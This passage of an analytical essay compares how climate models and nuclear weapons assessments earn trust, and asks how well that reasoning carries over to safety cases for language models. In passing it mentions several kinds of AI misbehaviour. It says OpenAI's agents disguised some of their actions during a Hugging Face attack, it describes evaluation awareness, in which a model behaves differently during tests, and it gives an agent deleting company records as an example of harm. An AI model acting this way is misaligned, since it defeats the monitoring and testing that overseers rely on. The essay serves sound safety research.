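| Three approvals from reviewers with a shared blind spot | 6.5% |

When reviewers share a blind spot, the second and third approvals add very little to the first. If the reviewers would approve anything, perhaps because they want to keep a client or haven't read the case, the chance stays at 20 per cent however many of them sign.

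Reviewers of AI safety cases could easily share a blind spot, because many come from the same small field as the AI specialists on an elicitation panel. Both reviews of Anthropic's 2025 report endorsed its estimate of the risk, but METR had seen a draft of the internal review, and both teams depended on Anthropic for evidence. Their agreement still gives the estimate some support, because METR was clearly willing to criticise the report, but less than if the two teams had gathered their own evidence and compared findings only afterwards.

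OpenAI's four assessors have separate tasks, so four favourable reports would mostly be single opinions on four subjects. This arrangement covers more subjects, but it offers little protection if one assessor makes a mistake.

A reviewer's independence matters less for an objection than for an approval. When Barrett and colleagues cite the CrowdStrike failure, a reader can look up what happened and decide whether it undermines DeepMind's claim, whatever the reviewers' background or motives. An approval gives the reader nothing similar to check, so its value depends on how carefully the reviewer looked. Reviews are therefore more useful when they list what the assessors examined, what they could not see and which objections they dropped, instead of giving only a verdict.

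Reviewers can also try to stay independent of one another. Barrett and colleagues recommend that each reviewer form an opinion before reading the developer's analysis or hearing from the rest of the team, as in Delphi and IDEA. A team with members from other industries is less likely to share the AI field's assumptions, although several members of the DeepMind team had to learn the safety case method first.

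A developer could also test its reviewers, as Cooke tests experts with seed questions. It could plant a few errors in a draft, such as a false statement about training, a missing hazard and a citation that doesn't support its claim, and correct them before anyone used the draft for a decision. If one reviewer caught errors that another missed, that would show the value of using both. Errors that everyone missed would suggest a shared blind spot, though the test would cover only the kinds of error the developer had thought to plant.

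## How do climate science and nuclear weapons science justify simulations they cannot prove correct?

Climate scientists have no second Earth on which to test their predictions of future warming. American weapons designers lost their most direct test in 1992, when the United States stopped exploding nuclear devices. Both groups now depend on computer simulations and have to persuade governments to act on the results.

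### What a successful prediction proves

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argue in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* that nobody can verify a numerical model of a natural system, if verifying it means showing that it is true. This is possible only in a closed system, such as a mathematical proof, where definitions fix the meaning of every symbol. A groundwater model is open because it depends on how easily water flows through the rock at every point, which geologists could know perfectly only by digging up the whole region. In practice, they measure it in a few places, usually on a much smaller scale than the model's blocks of rock.

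If the model then predicts the water levels correctly, that doesn't show the model is true. A different model might have predicted the same levels, or two wrong assumptions might have cancelled out. Oreskes and colleagues compare calling the model true to the mistake of concluding that it is raining because a writer is at home, when the writer had promised to stay at home and revise a paper if it rained.

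A good fit is even weaker evidence that a model is correct because modellers usually calibrate the model, adjusting its uncertain inputs until the output matches the observations. Some hydrologists keep back part of the data as a test, but when the model fails, they generally adjust it again, so the test data become part of the calibration. Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five cases in which researchers later checked a model's predictions against events, and none of the models had predicted accurately. Typically the modellers had misunderstood the system or had not foreseen a change in it. Five cases are too few to establish a general failure rate, but they show that a model can match past observations and still predict poorly.

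Observations can confirm a model to a degree. The more tests a model passes, and the more varied those tests are, the more likely it is that the model represents the system soundly. Oreskes and colleagues would therefore describe a model's performance as good, fair or poor instead of calling the model "verified". They suggest that the same limits apply to many artificial intelligence models.

Engineers sometimes appear to contradict this, but *The Reliability of Computer Predictions* (Babuška and Oden, 2006) disagrees with Oreskes and colleagues more about words than about what a test can establish. It argues that verification is possible with a high degree of confidence, using "verification" to mean checking that a program solves its equations correctly. Oreskes and colleagues also consider that check worthwhile and call it "bench-marking". Engineers use "validation" for checking whether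 the equations describe the world, and Babuška and Oden regard that as the major bottleneck.

### How climate modellers test their models

A climate model divides the atmosphere and oceans into a grid and calculates how air, water and heat move through it. Individual clouds are too small for the grid, so modellers represent their average effect with simplified formulas called parameterisations. The basic physics is well established, but the choice of formulas can introduce large errors.

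Testing starts with problems that have known answers. Easterbrook, in *Models, Data, and Wisdom*, lists the tests for ICON, a German climate model. In one, the program must reproduce the known behaviour of a shallow layer of water. In another, the developers stop a run and restart it, and the result must match an uninterrupted run exactly. They also simulate a planet covered entirely by ocean, which removes the complications of land. These tests can reveal programming errors, but a program can pass all of them and still have the wrong formula for clouds.

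Researchers test the formulas by studying individual processes. To find out how low clouds over subtropical oceans respond to warming, they have combined climate models with satellite observations and with detailed simulations that calculate the clouds explicitly. They found that these clouds amplify warming. Better understanding of clouds has cut the uncertainty about their overall effect by about half since 2013, according to *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks, and Climate Sensitivity*, by Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues. It is a chapter of the 2021 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research.

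Modellers then test the whole model on the past. The best measurements come from the twentieth century, but modellers have also used that period to tune their models, so a good match is partly a result of the tuning. An ice age is a harder test because conditions were so different, but the evidence is poorer because scientists infer ancient temperatures from indirect traces, such as the chemistry of sediments. Even thermometer records can contain errors. Easterbrook describes a case in which researchers found a sudden jump in the mid-twentieth-century temperature record that came from the measurements and not from the climate.

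Finally, modelling centres run the same experiments and compare results. The first round of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), in 1996, had 19 models from 16 centres, and the sixth, CMIP6, had 109 from 49. A result that appears in only one model probably depends on that team's choices. But a result that appears in every model may still come from an approximation they all share. The models are also those that research teams had available and were willing to submit, rather than a random sample of possible models.

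A model's success on one test may not carry over to another. Thompson, Frigg and Helgeson (2016), in *Expert Judgment for Climate Change Adaptation*, describe a comparison in which Linda Mearns and colleagues paired global models with regional ones and checked them against North American weather from 1980 to 2005. The pair that did best on the summer monsoon in the south-west did worst on summer rain in the north-east, and the researchers had difficulty finding anything in the models that explained the difference.

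### The IPCC's two scales

IPCC authors have to turn all this evidence into statements that a government can use. They have one scale for the probability of an outcome and another for their confidence in a finding. The main terms for probability, which the IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* and Thompson and colleagues explain, are these:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
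| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | More than 50% |

The confidence scale has five levels, from very low to very high. Authors choose a level based on the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence and how far it agrees. An author can call a range "very likely" and add that confidence in its upper end is only medium. Assurance 2.0 makes a similar distinction between a failure rate stated inside a claim and confidence that the claim is true.

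Neither scale works like a formula, as a projection from the IPCC's 2013 report shows. The report estimated how much warmer the world would be in 2100 than in the late twentieth century if emissions kept rising. The IPCC fitted a bell curve to one answer from each of the leading models, and 90 per cent of the curve lay between 2.6 and 4.8 °C. That would be a "very likely" range on the IPCC's scale, but the report called it only "likely".

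They had good reasons to lower the probability from 90 to 66 per cent. The models were subject to the same limits on computing power, used the same small set of parameterisations, and had all been tuned to the climate of the twentieth century, so they could all be wrong in the same way. Thompson and colleagues point out that the change allows up to 24 percentage points more probability that the real climate will fall outside the range. But the size of the change is the gap between two terms on the scale. It was settled through discussion, and no calculation showed that the models' shared errors justified 24 points rather than 10 or 40.

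### Climate sensitivity: the models' range and the assessed range

Equilibrium climate sensitivity is the warming that eventually follows a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide. Nobody can observe it directly, because the concentration has not yet doubled since pre-industrial times and the oceans are still warming in response to the carbon dioxide already added. Easterbrook recounts that Svante Arrhenius calculated 5.7 °C in 1895 and that a computer model by Syukuro Manabe gave 2 °C in 1967. The Charney Report of 1979, written for the US government, put the figure between 1.5 and 4.5 °C. The IPCC still gave that as the likely range in 2013.

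The CMIP6 models made the range of climate sensitivity look wider. In 2020 Mark Zelinka and colleagues examined 27 of them and found sensitivities from 1.8 to 5.6 °C. Climate Foresight's *The “hot model” problem* quotes the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather as saying that about a fifth of the models reached 5 °C or more. Skeptical Science's *Comparing climate models with observations* reports that the average model also warmed about 25 per cent faster than the real world over the past 55 years.

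Forster and colleagues trace the high sensitivity of some of the hot models to changes in how they treat clouds outside the tropics. Modellers had made these changes to bring the clouds closer to satellite observations. A model could thus improve on a test of one process and become less believable as a whole. One possible explanation is the cancellation that Oreskes and colleagues warned about, in which an old error in the clouds had been offsetting an error elsewhere. Hausfather and colleagues expect models to converge as they become more realistic, but note that single improvements can shift their sensitivity in the meantime (*Nature* comment, reproduced in part in Palm 2022, *Climate simulations*).

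The IPCC estimated climate sensitivity from four kinds of evidence instead of reporting the models' range as it stood: the physics of individual feedbacks, such as clouds; warming since the nineteenth century; ancient climates; and "emergent constraints", which are relationships across many models between sensitivity and something scientists can observe today.

| Estimate of climate sensitivity | Range | What the range means |
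|---|---|---|
| 27 CMIP6 models | 1.8 to 5.6 °C | Lowest and highest model |
| IPCC 2021, "very likely" | 2 to 5 °C | 90% probability |
| IPCC 2021, "likely" | 2.5 to 4 °C | At least 66% probability |

The IPCC's best estimate of climate sensitivity in 2021 was 3 °C, and its likely range was half as wide as in 2013. Sherwood and Forest (2023) observe in *Can uncertainty in climate sensitivity be narrowed further?* that scientists' views had hardly changed for many years before this. In 2013 the IPCC had less confidence in the models' range of future warming than the models' spread implied. In 2021 it had enough other evidence to give a narrower range than the models did.

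Some of the most sensitive models matched recent warming and ancient climates less closely than models inside the very likely range did, and some of the least sensitive also matched ancient climates less closely. The IPCC kept the high-sensitivity models because they show what an unlikely but disastrous outcome might look like. The assessed range itself depends partly on models, since the evidence on clouds and the emergent constraints both use them.

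Researchers who need projections of rainfall or daily extremes can't get them from a single assessed range, so they still have to choose models. Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle hot models* describes this as a side effect of the IPCC's decision. Skeptical Science reports that Hausfather and colleagues could reproduce the IPCC's projections using only models with a plausible short-term response to carbon dioxide, which included most of the models.

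### How a choice of evidence moves the answer

The assessed range looks more objective than it is. Marvel and Webb (2025), in *Towards robust community assessments of the Earth's climate sensitivity*, show how reasonable choices lead to different answers from the same kind of evidence. Both had worked on a large assessment of climate sensitivity published in 2020.

Take the coldest part of the last ice age, about 21,000 years ago. Bright ice sheets reflected more sunlight and the air held less greenhouse gas, so the Earth absorbed less energy. The size of this change, in watts per square metre, is the forcing. If the climate responds to warming and cooling in the same proportion, then

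sensitivity = forcing from doubled carbon dioxide × (cooling ÷ ice-age forcing).

Doubling carbon dioxide gives a forcing of about 4 watts per square metre. The 2020 assessment estimated the cooling and forcing by reviewing the literature. That same year, Jessica Tierney and colleagues instead used a new reconstruction of ancient temperatures.

| Ice-age evidence | Cooling | Forcing (W/m²) | Sensitivity from the formula | 5–95% range |
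|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 2020 assessment | 5.0 °C | 8.4 | 2.4 °C | 1.2 to 3.7 °C |
| Tierney and colleagues | 6.1 °C | 6.8 | 3.6 °C | 2.6 to 4.7 °C |

Marvel and Webb warn that the second reconstruction may be too cold and its uncertainty range too narrow, because it relies on prior assumptions from a single climate model. Choosing between the rows requires judging the quality of the studies, and the choice changes the central estimate by more than a degree.

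Scientists also have to choose the formula. Feedbacks may differ in a cold world, which would make the ice age an imperfect guide to the future. A modest correction for this, of the size judged most plausible in the 2020 assessment, raises the first estimate from 2.4 to 2.8 °C. A similar correction has an even larger effect on the estimate from recent warming. The oceans have not warmed in the pattern scientists expect in the long run, and the difference is probably holding back some of the warming for now. Correcting for this raises the sensitivity implied by Marvel and Webb's most likely value from about 2.6 to about 4 °C, although they say their correction may be too large.

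This uncertainty about future feedbacks also explains why the IPCC had high confidence in its lower limit of 2 °C but only medium confidence in its upper limit of 5 °C. The Earth has already warmed too much for a very low sensitivity to be credible, but recent warming cannot rule out stronger feedbacks later.

Combining several kinds of evidence can mislead. Suppose one method gives 2 °C and another 4 °C, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C. If an analyst treats them as independent measurements of the same quantity and multiplies the probabilities, the combined estimate is 3 °C, with a 90 per cent range of about 2.4 to 3.6 °C. That range excludes both methods' central estimates. The arithmetic is correct, but the disagreement should make the analyst question whether the methods are measuring the same thing. Marvel and Webb call this the "Twin Peaks problem", and the rules of probability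 cannot solve it unless the analyst first judges how the two kinds of evidence are related.

They also criticise earlier assessments, including their own, for handling disagreements between experts in ways that outsiders could not always follow. They want the organisers to fix the candidate formulas in advance and the experts to state their beliefs about each quantity as probabilities. An expert who was almost certain of a value that the evidence contradicted would then get less weight in the final average, without anybody having to exclude them.

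### Can expert judgement be better than a model?

Philosophers disagree about what entitles an expert to overrule a model. Thompson and colleagues defend overruling models on practical grounds. Climate models predict global average temperature better than anything else, yet the IPCC still reduced the probability it attached to the models' range. Predictions of local rainfall and heatwaves must be at least as uncertain, but many climate services give planners the models' output as if it were the probability of real events. Thompson and colleagues propose that experts use a formal elicitation procedure to weigh the models against physical theory, historical data and ancient climates.

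They respond to the complaint that this is subjective by arguing that modelling is subjective too, because somebody has to choose the models, the parameter values to try and the method of adding local detail. If no expert assesses how those choices affect the results, a policymaker with less knowledge will have to. They also argue that experts would not simply widen every range, since an expert may find that a model overstates the uncertainty or errs in one direction.

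This is a strong argument against accepting a model's probabilities without adjustment, but a weaker one for trusting whatever replaces them. An expert may know that a model ignores something important and still have no idea how much difference it makes.

In *Expert judgment in climate science*, Majszak and Jebeile (2023) make the bolder claim that judgement can extend models and sometimes replace them. A model contains only what its builders put in, but an expert can connect its results with measurements, theory and knowledge of how the model was built. They say experts also draw on tacit knowledge (practical know-how they can't fully put into words), intuition, and values, which influence what experts study and which errors they most want to avoid.

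Expert judgement is hard to inspect. No human can follow every calculation in a climate simulation, but the program records what the calculations are. An expert's intuition has no such written record, and Majszak and Jebeile accept that judgement is in this respect even more opaque than simulation. They justify relying on it by the expert's training and experience, and by a history of successful judgements, which gives some reason to trust the next one.

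Majszak and Jebeile's definition of a successful judgement is a problem because a judgement can meet it without being objectively true. It only has to answer the question at hand by bridging a gap in knowledge in the light of what the expert currently knows. An expert could therefore build up an excellent record with judgements that were consistently helpful but wrong. A record of correct predictions would be much better evidence, but nobody has one for equilibrium climate sensitivity, because the outcome is centuries away. Majszak and Jebeile also mention in a note that researchers on expertise have found adjusting a model's estimate by hand to be a fallible strategy.

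An expert's inability to explain a judgement matters less when results arrive quickly, because others can check the expert's record, as they can with a weather forecaster's hunches. When nobody will be able to check a prediction against an outcome, critics can examine only the written reasons for it. That is a reason to prefer Marvel and Webb's approach of separating the judgement into parts, even if it loses some of the expert's intuition.

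A further objection to both defences is that climate scientists learned what to expect partly from models, which they had built and adjusted to match what they expected. If earlier models gave sensitivities between 1.5 and 4.5 °C, a team whose new model gives 6 °C will look hard for a mistake, while a team whose model gives 3 °C may not. Thorsten Mauritsen and Erich Roeckner deliberately tuned one CMIP6 model, the German MPI-ESM1.2, towards a sensitivity of about 3 °C so that it would match the recorded warming. Their decision was reasonable and they published it, but the model's agreement with an expert who expected 3 °C adds almost no evidence for that figure.

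Climate science isn't circular, because temperature records, satellites and ice cores can contradict both models and experts. But experts who have learned from a model are not an independent check on it. The risk of circular reasoning is greatest at the high end of the range, where there are the fewest observations. *Expert Judgment in Climate Science* (2022), a conference abstract from the University of Bern, suggests that experts with different values can supply some of the missing independence. This could work if they look for different errors, but two scientists with opposing politics can still have learned the same mistake about clouds from the same model. It would help more if modellers announced in advance which data they would use for tuning and which for testing, and published the results regardless of the outcome.

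### Margins and uncertainties in nuclear weapons

The United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992, after more than 1,000 tests. Its weapons have since aged, and engineers have replaced some of their parts. Every year, three national laboratories have to judge whether the weapons would still work. Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore design the nuclear explosives, and Sandia is responsible for most of the other components. The laboratories rely on data from old tests, computer simulations, and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. Some of these experiments compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction.

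In the early 2000s, Los Alamos and Livermore adopted a framework called quantification of margins and uncertainties, or QMU. It divides the working of a weapon into steps and asks at each one how far the weapon is from failure. In a thermonuclear weapon, for example, a first stage has to release enough energy to set off a second. The margin M is the difference between the energy that the first stage should release and the minimum that the second stage needs:

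M = predicted value − minimum required value.

The uncertainty U combines the possible errors in both of those figures. If the ratio M/U is above 1, the margin is larger than the uncertainty. Assessors want it to be comfortably above 1 because U may be too small.

The real figures are secret, so this example uses invented units. Simulations predict that the first stage of a new weapon releases 100 units, and the second stage needs 70, so M is 30. The predicted output could be wrong by 12 units and the minimum by 9. If the two errors are independent, the usual way to combine them is to take the square root of the sum of their squares:

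U = √(12² + 9²) = 15, so M/U = 30/15 = 2.

Thirty years later, the assessors think that ageing has reduced the output by 6 units, and that this estimate could be wrong by 8. M falls to 24, and U rises to √(12² + 9² + 8²) = 17. The ratio is now about 1.4, which still looks acceptable. But if the assessors fear that all three errors could count against the weapon at once, they should add them. With the same physics and data, U is then 29 and the ratio is 0.83.

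The probability of failure at a ratio of 1.4 also depends on what the assessors mean by U. If U is one standard deviation of a bell curve, the chance that the first stage releases too little energy is about 8 per cent. If U is two standard deviations, the chance is about 0.2 per cent. If U is a strict limit on the error, the chance is zero. A reader can't tell from the ratio alone which of these the assessors meant.

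#### Where judgement sets M and U

Both figures in the subtraction that gives M depend on judgement. The predicted output comes from a program whose adjustable factors designers have set to match old tests, so it has the problem that Oreskes and colleagues describe in calibrated models. The minimum is often harder to establish, because designers mostly tested weapons they expected to work and relatively few tests showed exactly where failure begins. If a second team put the minimum for the aged weapon at 76 units instead of 70, M would fall from 24 to 18 and the ratio from 1.4 to just under 1.1.

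Assessors estimating U have to decide which errors to include, how large each might be and whether they are independent. Old tests can supply some of these numbers. Estimates of how ageing affects a component that nobody has tested at that age rely more on theory, small-scale experiments and specialists' opinions. A failure mode that nobody has thought of is left out of U and has no ratio of its own, so the list of steps, like a list of hazards, needs a claim that it is complete.

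The framework is useful in practice because it shows where a weapon is weakest. Engineers can sometimes respond by increasing the margin instead of improving the simulation, for instance by more frequently replacing the gas that boosts the first stage. In the example, gaining 10 units of output would raise the aged weapon's ratio from 1.4 to 2, while halving the uncertainty about ageing would raise it only to about 1.5.

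#### Who checks the judgement

Los Alamos and Livermore review each other's assessments, and each can run its own programs on weapons the other designed. If they get different values for M, they have to find out why. A law passed in 2002 also requires each laboratory to have a "red team" that challenges its annual assessment. The three directors report separately to the secretaries of energy and defence, who then report to the president. Each director has to say whether an underground nuclear test is necessary to resolve a problem.

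Outside panels examine the methods and some of the most important estimates. In 2006 JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists who advise the US government, reviewed the laboratories' work on how plutonium ages. It concluded that the plutonium cores of most weapon types would last at least 100 years, roughly twice the earlier official estimates. In 2008 a committee of the National Research Council endorsed QMU as a sound framework but wanted the laboratories to do more work on how they estimate and combine uncertainties.

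These reviewers can see secret data and have the expertise to repeat much of the analysis, which most outside reviewers of an AI safety case cannot do. They are still not fully independent, because both design laboratories learned from the same history of tests and secrecy keeps the number of qualified critics small. Fewer and fewer designers have also had their judgement tested. Those who worked before 1992 made predictions and then saw whether the explosion matched them, but most of their successors have only compared simulations with old records or with experiments on part of a weapon.

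## Where does the comparison with simulation sciences fail for learned systems?

Governments act on the results of climate simulations even though nobody can follow every calculation in them. Being unable to follow a calculation is not in itself a reason to distrust it, so a developer could reasonably ask why a safety case for a language model should need an account of what happens inside the network. But scientists have other reasons to trust their simulations, and most of those reasons are weaker for a language model, especially when the claim concerns rare and serious harm.

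### Trusting a calculation that nobody can follow

Philosophers call this problem epistemic opacity. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) calls a process opaque to a person who does not know every element that matters for justifying its result. The process is essentially opaque if human limits make it impossible to know all of these elements.

In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) distinguish two obstacles to checking a computation. A person may have no access to some of the steps, perhaps because the computer discards them, or may have access but not enough time to check them all. Someone who knows how a processor works could justify every step of a program that prints a greeting, but nobody could do that for a large simulation.

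People could not believe any weather forecast if they had to check every step behind it first. Humphreys concluded in a 2004 book, quoted in the lecture slides *In defense of reliabilist epistemology*, that "we must abandon the insistence on epistemic transparency for computational science". *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) extends the problem to deep neural networks and similarly argues that people may establish trust in a method without understanding how it works.

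Durán and Formanek propose computational reliabilism as the alternative. On this view, a researcher is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. They adapt the idea from the philosopher Alvin Goldman. In his example, a good espresso is a reason to expect another good one tomorrow only if it came from a reliable machine. Durán and Formanek add that researchers who call a method reliable must be able to say why, and they name four grounds: verification and validation, robustness, a record of successful and unsuccessful use, and expert knowledge.

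This is the strongest form of the comparison because it starts from the fact that nobody understands the whole calculation. The same four grounds could in principle justify trust in a language model.

### The four grounds applied to a language model

Verifying a climate model means checking the program against equations that come largely from physics known before the program was written. Engineers can likewise verify that their software runs a neural network as intended and that users get the same version the testers had. But no equation states what a language model should do with a request, so verification covers only how the network is run. Nearly everything else depends on validation, which compares results with the world.

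Validation requires more than high scores. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, discusses a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals using about 1,850 identity photographs. Its accuracy was about 95 per cent, but fell to 48 per cent when they retrained it on random labels, so the original result did not come simply from memorising the photographs. Durán still sees no justification for judging from a face that someone is a criminal, since criminality depends on laws and social conditions that a photograph doesn't show. An inability argument can have the same problem, because a low score on hacking exercises supports a claim about real attacks only if somebody has independent grounds for connecting the two.

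Scientists assess robustness by checking whether differently built models give similar results, as climate modellers do in CMIP. Durán and Formanek describe two simulations of a flu-like epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people, and the other divided the population into areas connected by travel. The simulated epidemics peaked at nearly the same time, but the second affected 5 to 10 per cent more people.

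This method uses several models to learn about one epidemic, whereas a safety case has to establish something about one model. If five companies' language models refuse to help with an attack, that shows very little about a sixth company's model. The nearest equivalent for a safety case is to study the same model using several methods that don't share an assumption.

A record of use is more promising, because developers know much about which training methods and safeguards have worked. But a record is evidence about a particular system in a particular setting. Durán's example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. It had some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched or came close to those of local doctors.

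Even within one hospital, reliability depends on which patients you count. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) considers a doctor who disagrees with a machine-learning system. Computational reliabilism seems to favour whichever is more reliable, but which one that is may differ between all patients, local patients and patients with one disease. The paper concludes that the theory can't yet settle such disagreements. A developer who cites a language model's good record has the same difficulty, because the model's record on millions of harmless requests for help with emails is weak evidence of how it will handle requests for help with a cyberattack.

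Durán and Formanek regard expert knowledge on its own as a rather weak ground for trusting a simulation, since it can be idiosyncratic. They accept that climate science relies on it more than on validation, because data are scarce. Climate experts can draw on well-established physics when they lack data, but experts on language models often lack both data and theory, which weakens climate science as a precedent for developers.

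### Differences that more testing would not remove

Conservation of energy limits what the real climate can do even under conditions nobody has observed, but no comparable law limits what a language model will do with a request unlike any in its tests. The lack of such a law matters most for the strongest safety claims, which usually concern situations that testers have not tried.

Developers also replace language models quickly. An update can improve average performance while making the model worse at the tasks a safety argument covers. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* uses the term "update opacity" for the difficulty of knowing how an update has changed a system. Climate modellers revise their programs too, but they can often say which formula they changed and which process it represents.

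Outsiders can help establish a system's reliability only if they have access to the evidence. Durán describes how a team using the BenevolentAI system proposed baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a treatment for COVID-19. Other researchers warned publicly that it might weaken some patients' defences against viruses. The original team largely accepted the concern, and further laboratory work supported the drug. The critics could take part because they could examine the proposal and knew the relevant biology. The company that built a language model often keeps the equivalent evidence private. Nuclear weapons work is secret too, but a rival laboratory with its own programs reviews each assessment. AI companies have no comparable duty to check one another's models, but they could accept one, so this difference is easier to remove than the lack of a theory.

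Evaluation awareness has no parallel in climate science. A climate model may fit old observations for the wrong reasons, but the atmosphere doesn't behave differently when it is observed.

Another difference is that evidence about a deployed AI system concerns the thing that might itself cause harm, as when an agent deletes a company's records. A climate model represents something separate from itself, and an error in it causes harm only if people act on the result. Weapons laboratories are in between, because they simulate a dangerous weapon using models that are not themselves dangerous.

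This last difference helps the developer in one respect. Climate scientists cannot rerun the twentieth century, but a developer can copy the actual system, give each copy a different request, alter part of the network and start again. These tests use the system itself rather than a model of it, so the only remaining gap is between the conditions of the test and those of use. For common failures that a tester can recognise, an AI developer may well have better evidence than a climate scientist. This advantage shrinks when the failure is rare, depends on a setting nobody can reproduce, or disappears during tests.

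### Building a reliable process around an unreliable model

Engineers sometimes don't need to understand a network if they can catch its errors. Rathkopf (2025), in *From Hallucination to Reliability*, argues that the whole workflow has to be reliable, not just the network. One of his examples is AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins and other molecules. The model sometimes predicts a compact shape for parts of proteins that have no fixed shape.

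Its developers reduced these errors but could not eliminate them, so they added checks. The system generates many candidate structures and ranks them. It penalises candidates in which atoms from different chains overlap, and favours those that leave more of the protein exposed to its surroundings, because regions without a fixed shape are usually exposed. A separately trained part of the network estimates how accurate each region is, so that users know which parts to treat with caution. The team tested these estimates on proteins outside the training data.

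Rathkopf uses this to answer the philosopher Ramón Alvarado, who objects that rigorous use of a model requires knowing how and why it fails. Rathkopf replies that scientists need only know when errors occur and understand the subject well enough to filter them out. This is a good reply in the case of proteins. AI developers do something similar when they monitor an agent or ask a person to approve its actions.

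But Rathkopf adds the condition that scientists must already understand the subject well. Chemists know that atoms can't overlap, but nobody has a complete set of rules for recognising harmful actions on a computer network. The errors also must not evade the filter. AlphaFold 3 doesn't hide bad structures from the ranking system, whereas OpenAI's agents disguised some of their actions during the Hugging Face attack.

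Rathkopf's other example, SEEDS, is protected in a different way. It generates large sets of possible weather maps from a few conventional forecasts. A typical set has 512 maps, so one physically impossible map can change an estimated probability by at most about 0.2 percentage points. This protection works as long as bad maps are not too common and don't all have the same error.

The actions of an AI agent don't average out like this. If an agent carries out 512 independent tasks, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a seriously harmful action, there is a 40 per cent chance of at least one such action, and the other tasks don't reduce the harm.

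### Can researchers learn what the parts do?

A more ambitious reply is that researchers could understand neural networks part by part, as they have with climate models. O'Loughlin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Moving beyond post hoc explainable artificial intelligence*, distinguish three levels of understanding. Instrumental understanding means knowing how well a model did on a test. Statistical understanding means knowing which inputs go with which outputs. Component-level understanding means knowing which part of the model explains a success or an error.

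O'Loughlin and colleagues give the example of the American climate model CESM2, which became unstable when researchers simulated the last ice age. When the researchers went back to the previous version's scheme for the tiny particles in clouds, the model behaved as expected. They then found and corrected mistaken particle concentrations in the new scheme. Such a diagnosis is not always possible, because the parts of a climate model interact in complicated ways. O'Loughlin and colleagues call this "fuzzy modularity" and claim only partial understanding even of conventional models.

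Machine-learning researchers have sometimes achieved the same. One neural network for weather prediction became unstable in forecasts longer than about ten days. Its developers traced the instability to a mathematical component that treated the Earth's surface as flat, which caused trouble at the poles. They replaced it with one designed for a sphere, and the new model remained stable in forecasts of up to a year.

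The developers could make that repair because they had chosen the component and knew what it was for. In a large language model, training determines what most of the parts do. O'Loughlin and colleagues describe an example closer to this, in which researchers found groups of artificial neurons linked to trees or doors in a network that generates images. When the researchers switched those groups on and off, the corresponding objects appeared or disappeared.

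Interpretability researchers have done similar experiments on language models. In 2024 a team at Anthropic found a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they amplified it, the model mentioned the bridge in answers to unrelated questions. In 2025 Anthropic researchers reported that a method for tracing the steps behind a model's answers gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. These results show that large networks are not completely inscrutable, but they fall well short of explaining a whole model.

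A safety case often needs a negative claim, which this kind of evidence is poorly suited to support. An experiment can show that one group of neurons helps to produce doors. To show that the network has no other way to produce a door, researchers would have to rule out every other group and combination of groups. Similarly, finding and suppressing a pattern linked to deception would not show that the model had no other way to deceive.

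Explanations based only on inputs and outputs are also weak because different methods can give incompatible explanations of the same prediction. O'Loughlin and colleagues cite a study in which 84 per cent of the practitioners interviewed had met such disagreements in their daily work. Developers therefore need a way to test explanations. In a 2026 conference abstract, *Earning Credibility in AI-Driven Climate Science*, O'Loughlin argues that understanding components helps scientists answer more questions about what would happen if something were different. This suggests that researchers should test an explanation by predicting how changing a component will affect behaviour in new cases, and then making the change.

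### What weather forecasters learn from the weather

Weather forecasting seems to be the best precedent for trusting a neural network because of its results. In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running a machine-learned model operationally alongside its physics-based one. The new model had scored better than the physics-based model on many measures, and nobody had to explain every parameter in the network before it went into use.

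Forecasters could rely on measured skill because they can keep checking forecasts against the actual weather. Suppose a model gives a 30 per cent chance of rain on 100 separate days, and it rains on 50 of them. If the days are independent and the forecasts are correct, 50 or more rainy days would occur less than once in 10,000 times, so forecasters would know within months that something was wrong. They can also compare an old model with a new one by scoring both on the same days.

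These comparisons are necessary even when a model produces many forecasts at once. If 30 of 100 simulated maps show rain, that doesn't by itself mean that the chance of rain is 30 per cent, because the maps come from the model, not from a sample of real days. Rathkopf explains that the SEEDS team corrected its forecasts for bias and checked the resulting probabilities against data it had held back. Even then, past success is a guide only if future conditions resemble those in the test, and judging whether they will requires knowledge of the weather.

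O'Loughlin and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained three neural networks to imitate part of a climate model. One had no physical constraints, another received a penalty during training for breaking conservation laws, and the third had layers that enforced those laws. The unconstrained network did best in the familiar climate but worst in one 4 °C warmer, which shows that measured skill can mislead when conditions change.

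Experts who estimate the risk of a rare catastrophe may have no series of outcomes with which to correct their estimate. Acting on the estimate can also prevent anyone from checking it. A rain forecast doesn't affect whether it rains, but if experts warn that a model could help someone cause an epidemic and the developer adds safeguards, the absence of an epidemic doesn't show whether the warning was right.

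Rare disasters also complicate the definition of reliability. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) responds to Humphreys's argument that extreme errors count against an algorithm's reliability however rare they are. For safety, Humphreys is surely right. A system that causes a disaster after a million harmless answers is unsafe, even though it was right almost all the time. A safety case has to limit the probability and severity of the worst errors separately, whatever the average score.

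### Shared software and one-off programs

Standard mathematical libraries are opaque to most programmers, who use them without reading the source code. Engelhardt (2026), in *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods*, argues that this trust is reasonable because such a library is "socially validated". Its methods are public, and millions of people have used it for decades and would probably have noticed a systematic error. A simulation that an AI model has just written is also opaque, but nobody else has used it. It may run smoothly and draw convincing graphs even when the physics is wrong, so the user has to do the checking that other people did for the library.

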